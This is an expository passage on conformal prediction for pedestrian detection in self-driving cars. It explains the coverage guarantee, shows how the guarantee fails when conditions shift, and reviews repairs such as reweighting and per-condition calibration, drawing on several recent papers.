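Unlike these estimates, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, and developers can add it to a trained network. They set aside n labelled examples and score how badly the network's answer fits the truth on each one, for example by the error in a pedestrian's distance. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold, where α is the miss rate they will accept. In service, the software reports every possible answer whose score would not exceed this threshold.

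With 999 examples and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that is 0.8 metres, and the network places a pedestrian at 30 metres, the software reports a range of 29.2 to 30.8 metres. The guarantee is

P(the reported set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though the ranges are then wide. It does require exchangeability, which means that every order of the 999 examples and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

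For very small miss rates, the method needs as much data as direct testing. If α is one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 examples. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of examples, n, and the software can guarantee coverage only by reporting every possible answer.

The guarantee also limits the error rate over all images, so the rate among accepted images can be higher than α. Suppose the software reports "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or both, and the car slows down whenever it reports both. A report of both can't be wrong, so all the errors are among the single answers. If α is 1%, up to 1.1% of the single answers can be wrong when 90% of images receive one, and up to 5% when only 20% do.

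*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also cautions that the guarantee does not apply to each condition separately. Suppose the range contains the pedestrian's true distance 99.5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 89.5% on wet nights. If wet nights make up 5% of the calibration data, overall coverage is the guaranteed 99%. If they make up 20% of service, coverage falls to 97.5%, and the miss rate is 2.5% instead of the permitted 1%.

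*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this effect by changing only how often each diagnosis occurred in the test data. The method met its guarantee on the original mix but not on the new one. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) identifies changes in weather, light and sensors as threats to exchangeability in driving. It reports that the practical consequences already appear when a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD is tested on the dataset CODA.

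*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more favourable result for predicting the paths of pedestrians and vehicles. Coverage averaged 90.9%, against a target of 90%, on five pedestrian scenes that the networks hadn't seen in training. But half the recordings from each new scene went into calibration, so this shows only that conformal prediction works after someone has collected labelled data in the new scene.

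In a second test, the researchers calibrated on nuScenes vehicles slower than 5 metres a second and got 99.8% coverage on faster ones. The paper concludes that coverage never falls short under a change of speed, but it tested only a change to vehicles that were easier to predict. Calibrating on fast vehicles and testing on slow ones might well give coverage below 90%. The paper is also wrong to say that the guarantee requires exchangeability but not identical distributions, because exchangeable examples always have the same distribution.

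### Missed objects and proposed repairs

For object detection, the guarantee may exclude the pedestrians who matter most, those the detector missed, because it only gives a range around detected ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for detection and describes two ways to account for missed objects. Developers can calibrate the detector's confidence threshold using a loss that penalises missed objects, or they can enlarge the boxes until they cover the missed objects. The second method fails on images without any detections, because there is no box to enlarge. In a study of railway signals, two of three pretrained detectors could not reach the target for this reason.

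The simplest way to handle changed conditions is to calibrate separately for each one. This takes at least 99 examples per condition at α = 1% and at least 999 at 0.1%, so it quickly becomes hard to collect enough for rare combinations of weather and light. All the detection studies that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews assume exchangeable images, and at most they calibrate separately for each type of object. It found only one method for adverse driving conditions, and that method's coverage was reported for all conditions together, which can't show whether the coverage held in any particular condition.

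Another repair is to reweight the calibration examples, as with test results, to match the conditions in service. In the wet-night example, each wet-night score would get a weight of 4 and every other score a weight of about 0.84. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the examples within each condition are still representative.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, a 2025 paper, proposes a method for cases where the developer has only unlabelled data from the new conditions. It estimates how far coverage may fall and adjusts the prediction sets to reduce the drop. A developer can detect changed conditions from unlabelled images, but can't tell from those images alone whether the network misjudges them, so any such method must also assume something about how the images relate to the errors. If the calibration data contain no fog, no weighting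 can make them represent it, so the developer has to collect labelled examples in fog or keep the car out of it.
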